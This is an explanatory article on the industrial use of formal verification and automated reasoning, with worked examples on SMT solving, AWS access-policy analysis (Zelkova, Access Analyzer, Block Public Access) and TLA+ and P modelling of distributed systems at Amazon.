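# Formal verification and automated reasoning in production cloud and AI systems: the industrial record since the 2010s

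## What formal verification is and what a proof covers

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a specification in every case the model covers. The system may be a processor, a program, a network protocol or a set of access rules. The model is a mathematical description of the system, sometimes as detailed as the source code and sometimes much simpler. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, for example that no anonymous user can read a certain file. Formal verification is part of the wider field of automated reasoning, which uses software to search for logical proofs or check them.

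Chip makers were the first large industrial users. In the 1990s Intel sold a processor with a faulty division circuit (the "FDIV bug"), and proofs about low-level circuits followed, as Fortune (2025) recounts. AMD and IBM invested in the same methods that decade, according to Amazon Science's *Automated reasoning's scientific frontiers*. In the 2000s the methods reached a few kinds of software, mainly transport systems and device drivers. Microsoft checked drivers with its Static Driver Verifier. Cloud companies began using the methods in the 2010s for storage, networking, cryptography and access control. Vendors now also offer them as a check on AI. That use is harder because a language model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules.

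### Testing and proof

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and checking the results. For almost any program, those inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Amazon Science's *A gentle introduction to automated reasoning* gives the example of a function in the programming language C that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, x and y, and reports whether x + y equals y + x. There are about 18 quintillion possible pairs. In a test that was stopped after 48 hours, a computer tried roughly 430 million pairs a second, a rate at which trying them all would take more than 1,360 years. An automated reasoning tool can prove in milliseconds, with one step of algebra, that the two sums are always equal.

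A proof covers every input but usually only one layer of the system, whereas a test runs the source code together with the compiler, runtime and processor, and so gives evidence about the whole stack for one input. Amazon Science concludes that proof will reduce the need for tests but never eliminate it.

Tools also can't settle every question. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "loops", so either result would be wrong. Practical tools therefore need a third output, "don't know", and sometimes they run out of time. Their users mostly rely on soundness, which means that a tool may fail to reach a verdict but never reports that a requirement is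 met when the model violates it.

### Putting a rule to a solver

Many verification tools use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for their hardest work. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied, meaning that some choice of values makes them true. A "theory" is the set of rules for one kind of data, such as arithmetic. *Propositional Logic*, part of Microsoft's guide to its Z3 solver, explains that a formula is true for all values exactly when its negation is true for none. A tool can therefore prove that a rule always holds by using the solver to show that no case violates it.

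Take a shop with a two-line discount rule:

1. If the order comes to $100 or more, subtract $20.
2. If the customer has a coupon, subtract a further $10.

The shop wants a guarantee that no bill is negative. Let t be the order total, which is zero or more, and p the final price. The solver receives the two lines as formulas, together with the negation of the requirement, p < 0. It reports "satisfiable" and returns the values t = 5, with a coupon, and p = −5. Those values are a counterexample, a concrete input or sequence of events that violates the specification.

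The shop now limits the coupon to orders of $10 or more and runs the check again. Four cases remain:

- With t at 100 or above and a coupon, p = t − 30, which is at least 70.
- With t at 100 or above and no coupon, p = t − 20, which is at least 80.
- With t from 10 up to 100 and a coupon, p = t − 10, which is at least 0.
- In every other case p = t, which is at least 0.

None of them allows p < 0, so the solver reports "unsatisfiable". That result is a proof that covers every possible order total.

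*Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) describes how SMT solvers organise the search. The SMT solver first replaces each arithmetic condition, such as t ≥ 100, with a true-or-false variable. A SAT solver, which handles only such variables, looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies the resulting formula. A separate arithmetic solver then checks whether any numbers match that combination. If none do, the SMT solver adds a clause that excludes the combination, and the search resumes. The process ends because there are finitely many conditions and so finitely many combinations.

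A SAT solver may take a long time to finish. SAT is NP-complete, and whether any method can solve every instance in polynomial time is the open P versus NP problem. But formulas from real systems tend to have structure that solvers can exploit, and solvers have improved. When Amazon Science compared past winners of the annual SAT competition on the same hardware and problems, the 2021 winner solved nearly four times as many problems within 1,000 seconds as the 2010 winner.

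### Other methods

Model checking systematically explores the states a system model can reach, looking for a counterexample. A state is a snapshot of whatever matters to the question, such as which server holds a lock and which messages are in transit. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Turing Lecture*, date the field to papers of 1981. They note that a failed check produces a whole execution leading to the error, which helps engineers find its source. Ten components with ten states each can combine in up to ten billion ways, and Clarke, in *Model Checking*, describes a 27-year effort against this "state explosion" problem. Engineers usually respond by reducing the model to what affects the property being checked. Amazon's engineers, for example, write compact models of their designs in the specification languages TLA+ and P.

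Deductive verification attaches logical conditions to code, an idea that Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare introduced in the late 1960s. A precondition must be true when a procedure starts, and a postcondition must be true when it ends. For a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N, the precondition is N ≥ 0 and the postcondition is that the total equals N(N+1)/2. Since the loop may run any number of times, the programmer also supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that the total after n passes is n(n+1)/2. This is true at the start, when n and the total are both 0. If it is true after n passes, the next pass adds n+1, and n(n+1)/2 + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2, which is the same formula with n+1 in place of n. When the loop stops, n equals N, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

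Dafny is a programming language for this style of work. LEAP at Chapman explains that Dafny's verifier translates such steps into formulas and passes them to Z3, and that the programmer sees any failure in the editor. According to Dafny's guide, the verifier also proves that the program never divides by zero, never reads past the end of an array, and terminates except in loops marked as endless.

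A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL, in which people or AI write proofs and a small core, called the kernel, checks each step. Proof assistants can handle statements far beyond the reach of automatic solvers, but a person or AI has to supply the argument. Finding a proof is harder than checking one, which often takes time proportional to the proof's length, according to Amazon Science. Confidence in a checked proof then depends mostly on the kernel being correct. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels, two of them written in the language Rust, that a sceptic can use to recheck a proof.

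Static analysis examines code for errors without running it, often without a full proof. A sound tool reports every possible error of a given kind, but it usually also raises many false alarms, and developers stop reading them. Some tools therefore give up soundness to varying degrees, missing some bugs so that most of their reports are right.

In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai call several lighter techniques "semi-formal". In property-based testing, an engineer states a general property and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. Fuzzing feeds a program random or malformed data to provoke crashes. Runtime monitoring compares a running system's behaviour with its specification. A related technique, differential testing, runs two implementations on the same inputs and looks for disagreement. None of these techniques proves anything about inputs the program never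 received. But they do exercise the real code, and a formal specification can define the correct behaviour for all of them.

### Where a true proof can mislead

A system can fail even when every step of its proof is correct. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, the model may differ from the running system, or an assumption in the proof may be false.

The discount rule has a specification problem. Without a coupon, a $99 order costs $99, but a $100 order costs $80. The proof is still valid because the shop's specification requires only that a bill never be negative.

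Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports similar gaps in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. Nine of the thirteen vulnerabilities reported were in code that no proof covered. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant in ML-KEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Cryspen, which makes libcrux, had acknowledged bugs in the library's unverified parts in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, but said it knew of none in the verified code. The four flaws in the specifications and proofs are more worrying, because code proved to match a mistaken specification contains the same mistake.

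Better tools only partly help here. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon, names two obstacles in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*. One is autoformalization, which means automatically translating ordinary language into formal logic, now usually with a language model. The other is getting a group of people to agree on what their rules mean, since they often discover the contradictions only when they try.

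The classic case of a model that differs from the running system is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* included a version with a proof of correctness, but the proof was about mathematical integers, which have no maximum size. The program computes a midpoint as (low + high)/2, and on a computer with 32-bit integers, a sum above 2³¹ − 1 wraps round to a negative number. The search can therefore fail on lists of about a billion items or more, as Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra*. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. A solver with a theory of fixed-width integers can find the error, and de Moura and Bjørner give the counterexample low = high = 2³⁰.

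Proofs about protocols have the same weakness. In 2017 researchers published the KRACK attacks on WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi traffic. The attacks make a device reinstall an encryption key already in use, but they didn't violate any of the properties that earlier formal work had proved. A model detailed enough to detect them came only later, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. Even a good protocol model doesn't show whether the code on the servers follows the protocol.

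Trusted assumptions are everything a proof takes for granted, including the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and, strictly speaking, the specification. *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with one of the most thorough proofs in existence. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and that no attached device bypasses the processor to write to memory. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover leaks through timing. On some processors the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because a separate tool verifies its output. seL4's developers advise anyone who doubts the result to worry about these assumptions before the proof checker.

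Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 experiment in which another AI agent fuzzed the program. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written a theorem, and a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean proof about a program assumes to be correct. A malformed 156-byte file was enough to trigger either bug. Lean's release notes record a fix for the overflow on 14 April.

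## Amazon's access policies: checking who can reach what

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, presented its Automated Reasoning Group to the public in 2016. Byron Cook, who founded the group, told AWS in an interview that he chose the name because he wanted to automate all of the reasoning in formal verification. At a first Demo Day that year, the group showed AWS's security staff several prototypes, including Tiros, which finds mistakes in how customers' networks are set up. According to Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, the group's own history, Tiros now powers two products, Amazon Inspector and Reachability Analyzer. Part of the work split off and became Zelkova, which analyses access policies. It supports IAM Access Analyzer, which lists who can reach a customer's data, and S3 Block Public Access, which stops customers from accidentally opening their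 files to everyone. Other demonstrations led to proofs about cryptographic, storage and virtualization code.

By 2018 the group had more than 20 people, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018). Cook wrote that year that calls from AWS services to the group's tools had risen by four orders of magnitude during 2017, and said proofs were drawing customers to AWS. AdaCore sells verification tools, and nearly all the figures on Zelkova come from Amazon's staff. Cook also described problems in an October 2019 talk. CPS-VO's notes on it, *Formal Methods at Scale*, list a shortage of experts, advanced tools that only insiders with PhDs could use, and the lack of a proof that the SMT solvers were sound.

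### Turning a policy into a formula

AWS customers control access to their data with policies written in the language of AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. A policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions, such as reading a file, to certain principals (users, accounts or services) on certain resources. It may add conditions, for example on the network a request comes from. AWS grants a request only if at least one Allow statement matches it and no Deny statement does, regardless of the order of the statements.

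That rule is simple, but policies can be hard to read because any Deny may cancel part of any Allow. Some customers wrote scripts that searched for risky patterns, such as a wildcard standing for "everyone", but these scripts ignore much of what a policy means. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018), the paper on Zelkova, gives the example of a message queue that accepts messages from anyone, provided that they come from one named source. If the customer adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to that condition, it means "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source then passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

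Zelkova avoids this by translating the meaning of the whole policy into logic. Each statement becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests it matches. If the Allow statements are A₁, A₂ and so on, and the Deny statements are D₁, D₂ and so on, the policy becomes

(A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …).

The formulas inside use three main kinds of data:

- Names of principals, actions and resources are strings. The pattern "cs2\*/Exam\*", where an asterisk stands for any run of characters, becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam". Some patterns need extra care. The string "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it doesn't match "ab\*bc" because the two pieces would have to share a b, so Zelkova excludes it explicitly. Patterns with more than two asterisks become regular expressions, a more general and slower notation.
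- Internet addresses are bit vectors, meaning rows of bits of a fixed length. The range 11.22.33.0/24 covers every address with the same first 24 bits, so the formula masks out the last eight and compares the rest.
- Numbers are integers, which the policy language can compare but not add or multiply.

Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y if X allows no request that Y refuses, so a solver looks for a request that satisfies "X and not Y", just as it looked for a negative bill in the discount example. Suppose X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver finds no request that X allows and Y refuses, but it finds many that Y allows and X refuses, such as a stranger reading the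 class roster. A customer can also write a requirement in the same policy language, for example "nobody reads these files except from the university's network", and compare the real policy with it.

The wildcards make this problem PSPACE-complete, so it is believed to be harder than SAT. Most real policies are much easier to check. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues timed Zelkova on one million randomly chosen questions, and it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3, another general solver, CVC4, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that Amazon built for regular expressions. Across two million checks, Z3 was fastest about 96% of the time and Z3Automata only 525 times. Amazon kept Z3Automata because the other two often never finished on those cases. For instance, neither could determine whether any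 string matches "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". A person can see that none does, because the first pattern is the second with an extra b required after the a.

### Asking who has access

Zelkova came with some standard checks, but for anything else a customer had to work out what mattered, express it as a policy and interpret the result, which few could do. The abstract of a 2020 HCSS talk by AWS staff, *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services*, lists "getting users to specify correctness" among the difficulties they faced. AWS later said that writing a specification took a great deal of work and produced only a yes or no, which did not show whether the specification itself was right.

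AWS replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". IAM Access Analyzer, launched on 2 December 2019, takes a policy and returns findings that each describe who has access. The customer then decides whether that access is intended. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain the method in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, using a policy with three statements. In the example, "vpc" stands for virtual private cloud, a customer's private network inside AWS.

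1. Allow requests from vpc-a or vpc-b.
2. Allow requests from organisation o-2.
3. Deny requests from vpc-b unless the organisation is o-1.

There are too many possible requests to try them all, with 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. But this policy names only two networks and two organisations, so it treats all the others alike. That leaves three kinds of network and three kinds of organisation, or nine cases.

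| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Statement 1 allows every case in the top and middle rows. Statement 3 then removes every case in the middle row except o-1, but leaves the top row unchanged. Only statement 2 applies to the bottom row, and it allows only o-2. In total, five of the nine cases are allowed.

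Access Analyzer could report those five cases as they stand. With more fields the list would soon be too long to read, and checking every case would be slow, so the tool tries broad descriptions first and splits them only when it must. It starts with "any network, any organisation" and has Zelkova check whether this description covers an allowed request that no narrower one would. The only candidates are requests from an unnamed network and an unnamed organisation, which the policy denies. The tool therefore moves on to four narrower descriptions: vpc-a with any organisation, vpc-b with any organisation, o-1 from any network and o-2 from any network. It tests each with an unnamed value in the open field. For vpc-a and o-2 the policy allows the request, so both become findings. For vpc-b and o-1 it doesn't. The one combination still uncovered is vpc-b together with o-1, which the policy allows.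 After six checks, the customer sees three findings:

- Requests from vpc-a have access.
- Requests from o-2 have access.
- Requests from vpc-b have access if they come from o-1.

The second finding is a little too broad, because the policy denies o-2 when the request comes through vpc-b. The three findings together cover six cases, but the policy allows only five. An exact finding would have to be something like "o-2, but not through vpc-b", and AWS decided that such exceptions would make findings harder to judge. The broader findings are still safe to rely on because every request that the policy allows falls under some finding, so a customer who is happy with all the findings can be happy with the policy. However, the customer may sometimes worry about access that nobody has.

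To see whether the lists stay short on real policies, Backes and colleagues sampled 1,387 policies in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the tool reported at most a fifth of the possible findings, and for 85% at most half. In all but one policy, each finding took less than 430 milliseconds on average. The shortcut didn't help with 15% of the policies, for which the tool had to check every possible finding.

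AWS also had to decide which access was worth reporting. It let customers treat their own account or organisation as a "zone of trust" and reported only access from outside it, which made it possible to switch the service on with one click. The service produces no finding when an employee inside the zone has far too much access, and its findings help only if someone reads them. Customers still have to specify which access they intend, but they do so by judging findings one at a time, which is much easier than writing a specification in advance.

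Some customers want to prove rules of their own. Stedi, a company that stores business data for others, wanted to show that its employees could never reach customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the checker for AWS policies that the company built on top of Z3. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk, describes a similar project, which the speakers undertook because they wanted to check policies before deploying them and some customers had no direct access to Zelkova.

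### Deciding what counts as public

S3, AWS's file storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. Its Block Public Access feature can reject a policy that would make a bucket public. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) report in *Block Public Access* that the feature checks millions of policies a day. Customers don't have to provide a specification, so AWS had to write a definition of "public" that would suit everyone.

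The definition starts from trusted entities, such as a particular account or network that the policy names. The tool removes the parts of a policy that grant access only to these, and a solver then looks for any request that the remaining parts allow. If it finds one, the policy is public. Internet addresses didn't fit this scheme. A large company may own millions of them, but a policy that lists hundreds of large ranges can effectively open a bucket to the whole internet. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS talked to customers and then set the limit at one "/8" block, which holds 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses. A policy that allows more than that counts as public.

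SMT solvers are good at finding one solution but poor at counting them all. D'Antoni and colleagues therefore sorted the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike, tested one address from each group, and added up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows. In their example, Alice may connect from 14.0.0.0/7 and Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, while a Deny statement excludes 14.0.0.0/8. Each /7 range contains two /8 blocks of 2²⁴ addresses. The Deny statement removes one of Alice's blocks, leaving her 2²⁴ addresses, while Bob keeps all 2²⁵ of his. The total is three times the limit of 2²⁴, so the policy is public.

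A result of "not public" proves only that a bucket is not public under AWS's definition. A bucket open to exactly one /8 block would pass, even if thousands of unrelated people used those addresses. This threshold may well be the best available, but AWS chose it by judgement.

### Beyond a single policy

Zelkova models one policy at a time, but AWS often checks several before it grants a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in account 111 that wants to read a bucket called Photo in account 222. (A role is an identity that people or programs can take on.) AWS grants the request if the bucket's policy allows account 111 and Ace's own policy allows the request, because the bucket's owner has trusted account 111 and that account has passed the permission on to Ace. If either policy is missing, AWS refuses.

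Running Zelkova on each policy and combining the answers gives the wrong result in the last case. The bucket's policy names "111" and not "111/Ace", so on its own it doesn't seem to let Ace in. Barnett and colleagues built a new tool that models how permissions are passed on and uses Zelkova for the individual policies. They compared it with the real authorization engine on about 1,500 test cases, which covered the combinations of policy types and of verdicts from each policy, and found no disagreement. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation exactly. It gave wrong answers in two edge cases, and AWS corrected the documentation. These tests don't prove that the model matches the engine, but they cover the part that Zelkova left out. Amazon uses the tool internally for jobs such as finding everyone who could reach stored payment or health records, and it handles about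 two million requests a week.

Tiros applies the same approach to networks. It translates the configuration of a customer's network into logic and checks whether traffic could travel from one point to another. *Reachability Analysis for AWS Based Networks* describes several such translations, each for a different kind of reasoning engine. Reachability Analyzer, the product built on Tiros, considers all possible paths without sending any traffic. If none is open, it identifies the component blocking the way. Because it checks only the configuration, it may report an open path to a server whose software has crashed.

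### A billion solver calls a day

In 2022 AWS reported that its access-policy tools had gone from a thousand SMT solver calls a day to a billion within five years. Much of that growth came from automation, with Access Analyzer rerunning whenever a customer changes a policy and also at regular intervals in case it missed a change. The figure shows how widely the tools run, but not how many mistakes they have caught. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, published by Amazon Science in 2026, reports about one billion calls a day for cvc5 alone, the successor to CVC4. That total includes other products, such as the Bedrock Guardrails feature that checks language models' answers, so it doesn't show how much policy checking has grown since 2022.

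At this scale, small changes in a solver's speed can cause trouble for customers. AWS had planned to replace CVC4 with cvc5, partly because cvc5 could produce proofs of its answers. Engineers compared the two on about 15,000 Zelkova queries that took between 1 and 30 seconds, with a 30-second limit on each run. cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 had not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved.

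When Zelkova times out on a bucket, the only sound choice is to treat the bucket as public, since calling it private might expose it. Block Public Access then cuts off access, even for authorized users, so a bucket that used to work can stop working although nobody has changed its policy. AWS gave the example of a smart lock that depends on such a check, whose owner could be locked out of the house. Treating the bucket as public keeps the data secret but can make it unavailable, and AWS concluded that even one such regression was unacceptable.

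The engineers found and fixed the cause of some of the timeouts, but CVC4 remained about twice as fast on many of the easier queries. The difference also mattered because the check runs while the customer waits for a new policy to take effect. AWS kept CVC4 and added cvc5 beside it. The next version of cvc5 was again faster on some queries and slower on others. Clark Barrett, the Stanford professor who has worked on this family of solvers for more than two decades, told Amazon Science that a change to the code makes things better 80% of the time and worse 20%.

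Even the order of a formula's parts can affect how long a solver takes. When AWS shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables in the same benchmark queries, which leaves their meaning unchanged, cvc5's running times varied more than CVC4's, and several queries timed out. Outside AWS, *CloudSec* (2023), which presents an independent tool for checking cloud policies, also reports uneven solver performance. Z3 hung on one comparison while cvc5 found a proof, and the reverse happened on another.

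Running many solvers at once is a reasonable answer to this, and later figures support it. When D'Antoni and colleagues tested 700,000 policies containing internet addresses, about 72% were trivial. A newer solver called NFA2SAT was fastest on 15% and cvc5 on 13%. Z3, which had been fastest about 96% of the time in 2018, was fastest on fewer than one in a thousand. The two samples contain different questions, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the solvers, but they do show that relying on any single solver could have become a poor choice over time. With the better of two encodings, only seven of the 700,000 policies exceeded the three-second limit that Block Public Access now uses.

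### Checking the solvers

A larger portfolio also means more software to trust, because the system uses the fastest solver's answer even if it is wrong. If a solver finds that a forbidden request is possible, it can output the request, and a simple program can confirm that the policy allows it. A finding that no such request exists can't be checked this way, but customers rely on that finding when a bucket is declared private.

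The remedy is for the solver to write out its reasoning as a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. SAT solvers have done this for years. SMT solvers lagged behind because they combine many kinds of reasoning, and producing proofs often meant switching off their best techniques. Researchers at Amazon and several universities have since closed much of the gap. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues) shows that cvc5 can produce complete, independently checkable proofs for real problems. Tinelli's 2024 talk *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT*, on work that AWS partly funded, reported tests that included problems from industrial partners. cvc5's proofs were detailed in the great majority of cases, and producing them added little to its running time. *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic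 Theories* (2024) extends a standard SAT proof format to the kind of reasoning that AWS uses on networks.

These proofs could let AWS check each "no" answer separately, but checking takes time, and Block Public Access has three seconds to answer. AWS would also need checkable proofs from every solver in the portfolio, or it would have to wait for a solver that can supply one. When D'Antoni and colleagues described the production system in 2024, Zelkova still returned the first answer to arrive.

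## Amazon's distributed systems: checking designs and running code

Unlike an access policy, which is a fixed text that a solver can treat as a single formula, a storage service is a set of programs on many machines that exchange messages, crash and restart. Some of its worst bugs appear only when several events happen in a particular order. The engineers who built Amazon's services began working on such bugs in 2011, five years before AWS publicly presented its Automated Reasoning Group.

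Amazon's use of formal methods started with Chris Newcombe, who was unhappy with the quality of several systems he had designed and reviewed. Their safeguards detected problems and recovered from them, but no safeguard can bring back data that a bug has destroyed. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) recounts that he had shared the common view that formal methods suited only tiny problems. He reconsidered after the researcher Pamela Zave used a modelling language called Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected protocol from MIT. But Alloy couldn't easily describe some of the data structures Amazon needed. Newcombe then came across TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in the appendix of a paper.

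His colleagues had little time to try it until Tim Rath wanted more confidence in the design of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Amazon launched DynamoDB in January 2012.

### What a TLA+ model contains

A TLA+ model describes a system's design rather than its code. It has variables, whose values together make up a state. The model defines the possible starting states, the steps the system can take and the conditions under which each step can happen. Engineers also include events in the environment, such as a lost message, a crashed server or an operator's mistake. They then state the properties they want the system to have. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as the system losing saved data. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting a reply.

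The model checker, TLC, explores every state the model can reach from its starting states. To limit state explosion, engineers usually run it on a small instance of the system. If TLC finds no errors, that result covers every order of events in that instance, but engineers must still judge whether a larger one could behave differently.

Here is a small model with two workers, A and B, that keep a service's list of addresses up to date. It is a simplified version of the design behind the outage of October 2025. A planner issues numbered plans, and the variable "active" holds the number of the plan in use. A worker picks up the newest plan, p, and takes three steps:

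1. Check that p is greater than the active number, and drop the plan if it isn't.
2. Install the plan, which makes p the active number.
3. Delete every plan numbered p − 2 or lower.

The invariant is that the active plan still exists. Suppose A picks up plan 2 and is slow to install it, and B meanwhile picks up plan 4.

| Step | Active plan | Deleted plans |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | None |
| A checks plan 2 (2 > 1, so it continues) | 1 | None |
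| B checks plan 4 (4 > 1, so it continues) | 1 | None |
| B installs plan 4 | 4 | None |
| A installs plan 2 | 2 | None |
| B deletes plan 2 and anything older | 2 | 1 and 2 |

The service is now using a plan that no longer exists. A's check was correct when A made it but out of date by the time A acted on it. Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which worker acts first.

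Two workers with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, counting the steps A skips after a failed check. The invariant fails in the six where B installs its plan between A's check and A's installation. A person can work through 20 orders on paper, but a few more workers and plans would produce too many.

The fix is to make the check and the installation a single step that nothing can interrupt. The active plan's number can then only rise. Workers delete only plans numbered at least two below one they have installed, so they never delete the active plan, and a deleted plan can never become active again. This argument holds for any number of workers and plans.

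The person who writes a model decides what counts as one step, and a bad choice can hide a bug. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) started from a model that ChatGPT had translated from another modelling language. That model treated a worker's whole job as one step, so no race could occur. The race appeared when he split the job into three steps.

### What the first models found

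Rath had already tested DynamoDB on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also run long stress tests on real hardware and written informal proofs that found several bugs in early designs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Running on a cluster of ten machines, the model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more of them would not have found it.

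Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, so he added it to the model, and TLC found that the problem could still occur in another way. A stronger fix passed the same check.

Newcombe and colleagues list the results for six components. PlusCal, which appears in the table, is a notation closer to ordinary programming than TLA+, and a tool translates it into TLA+. EBS is AWS's virtual disk service.

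| Component | Length of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3: network algorithm | 804 lines of PlusCal | Two bugs, and others in proposed optimisations |
| S3: moving data in the background | 645 lines of PlusCal | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 lines of TLA+ | Three bugs |
| EBS: volume management | 102 lines of PlusCal | Three bugs |
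| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 lines of PlusCal | No bugs found, but a liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines of TLA+ | One bug, and an optimisation confirmed |

The checker missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers hadn't asked it to check liveness.

By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and engineers at every level had learned it well enough to get useful results in two to three weeks. These figures come from TLA+'s advocates inside Amazon and don't include a count of models that found nothing. I still think they deserve some weight, because several of the bugs TLA+ found had survived reviews and tests that most companies would consider thorough.

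Newcombe and colleagues say they do not know whether the code matches the checked design, which engineers usually asked about when they heard of the method.

### P and strong consistency in S3

Brooker and Desai report that many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ as it spread beyond the first teams. They attribute this to the language, which looks more like mathematics than programming. Most of the early users had chosen TLA+ themselves, and some learned it on evenings and weekends, which may explain why they found it easier.

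Since 2019, AWS has been developing an alternative called P, which began at Microsoft and was used there by the team behind Windows 8's USB drivers. An engineer describes each component as a state machine, which waits for a message, changes its state and perhaps sends messages of its own. A lock server, for example, has the states "free" and "held". If a request arrives while the lock is free, the server grants it and moves to "held". If the lock is already held, the server replies with an error. This way of thinking is familiar to most of Amazon's developers, who already build services that send each other requests. P's checker explores different orders of messages and failures.

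The best-known use of P is in S3. Until December 2020, someone who overwrote a file and read it straight back might get the old version. Vogels (2021), in *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency*, explains that S3 kept information about files in a cache built to survive failures, and that in rare cases a write went through one part of the cache and a read through another. Bypassing the cache would have slowed S3 down, so the team designed a protocol to keep the parts of the cache in agreement, similar to those that synchronise the cores of a processor.

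According to P's *Case Studies*, engineers modelled all the core protocols involved and checked them for strong consistency, meaning that a read always returns the latest write. Brooker and Desai credit P with removing several design bugs early, but don't say how many. In a smaller project, engineers modelled the protocol for over-the-air updates to AWS's FreeRTOS devices and found three bugs in the P model that pointed to possible faults in the implementation.

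Checking a design can also make it faster, because engineers can try changes they would otherwise consider too risky. While modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines, a team using P and TLA+ found a way to reduce the commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5, so it now waits for three messages in a row instead of four.

### From the design to the code

AWS built PObserve in 2023 to help check that running code matches its P model. Services record their actions in structured logs, and PObserve checks afterwards whether the P specification allows those actions. In an example from P's documentation, a log shows a lock server granting a lock that another client already holds, and PObserve reports that the server should have returned an error instead of a success. PObserve can check logs from both tests and production systems, but it covers only events that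 occurred and that the service logged.

The S3 team used a different method for ShardStore, the software that stores S3's data on disks. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021), Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues considered a full proof impractical for such a large and constantly changing program. (AWS does prove properties of some smaller pieces of code, such as parts of its Firecracker virtual machine software.) They instead wrote reference models, which are simple programs that behave as the real components should. For example, ShardStore's index uses an elaborate tree spread across memory and disk, while its reference model is a hash table, a basic structure for looking up values by key. The implementation has 44,048 lines, the reference models have 450, and the code for the checks adds another 8,422.

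The main check is a form of property-based testing. A tool generates a random sequence of operations, such as "store 7 under key 1", "read key 1" and "restart", runs it on both the implementation and the model, and compares the results after each operation. Reads of random keys would rarely hit a key that had been written, so the tool favours keys it has already written. When the results differ, the tool makes the failure easier to debug by removing operations and shrinking values for as long as the failure persists. It cut one failing sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations, including one crash.

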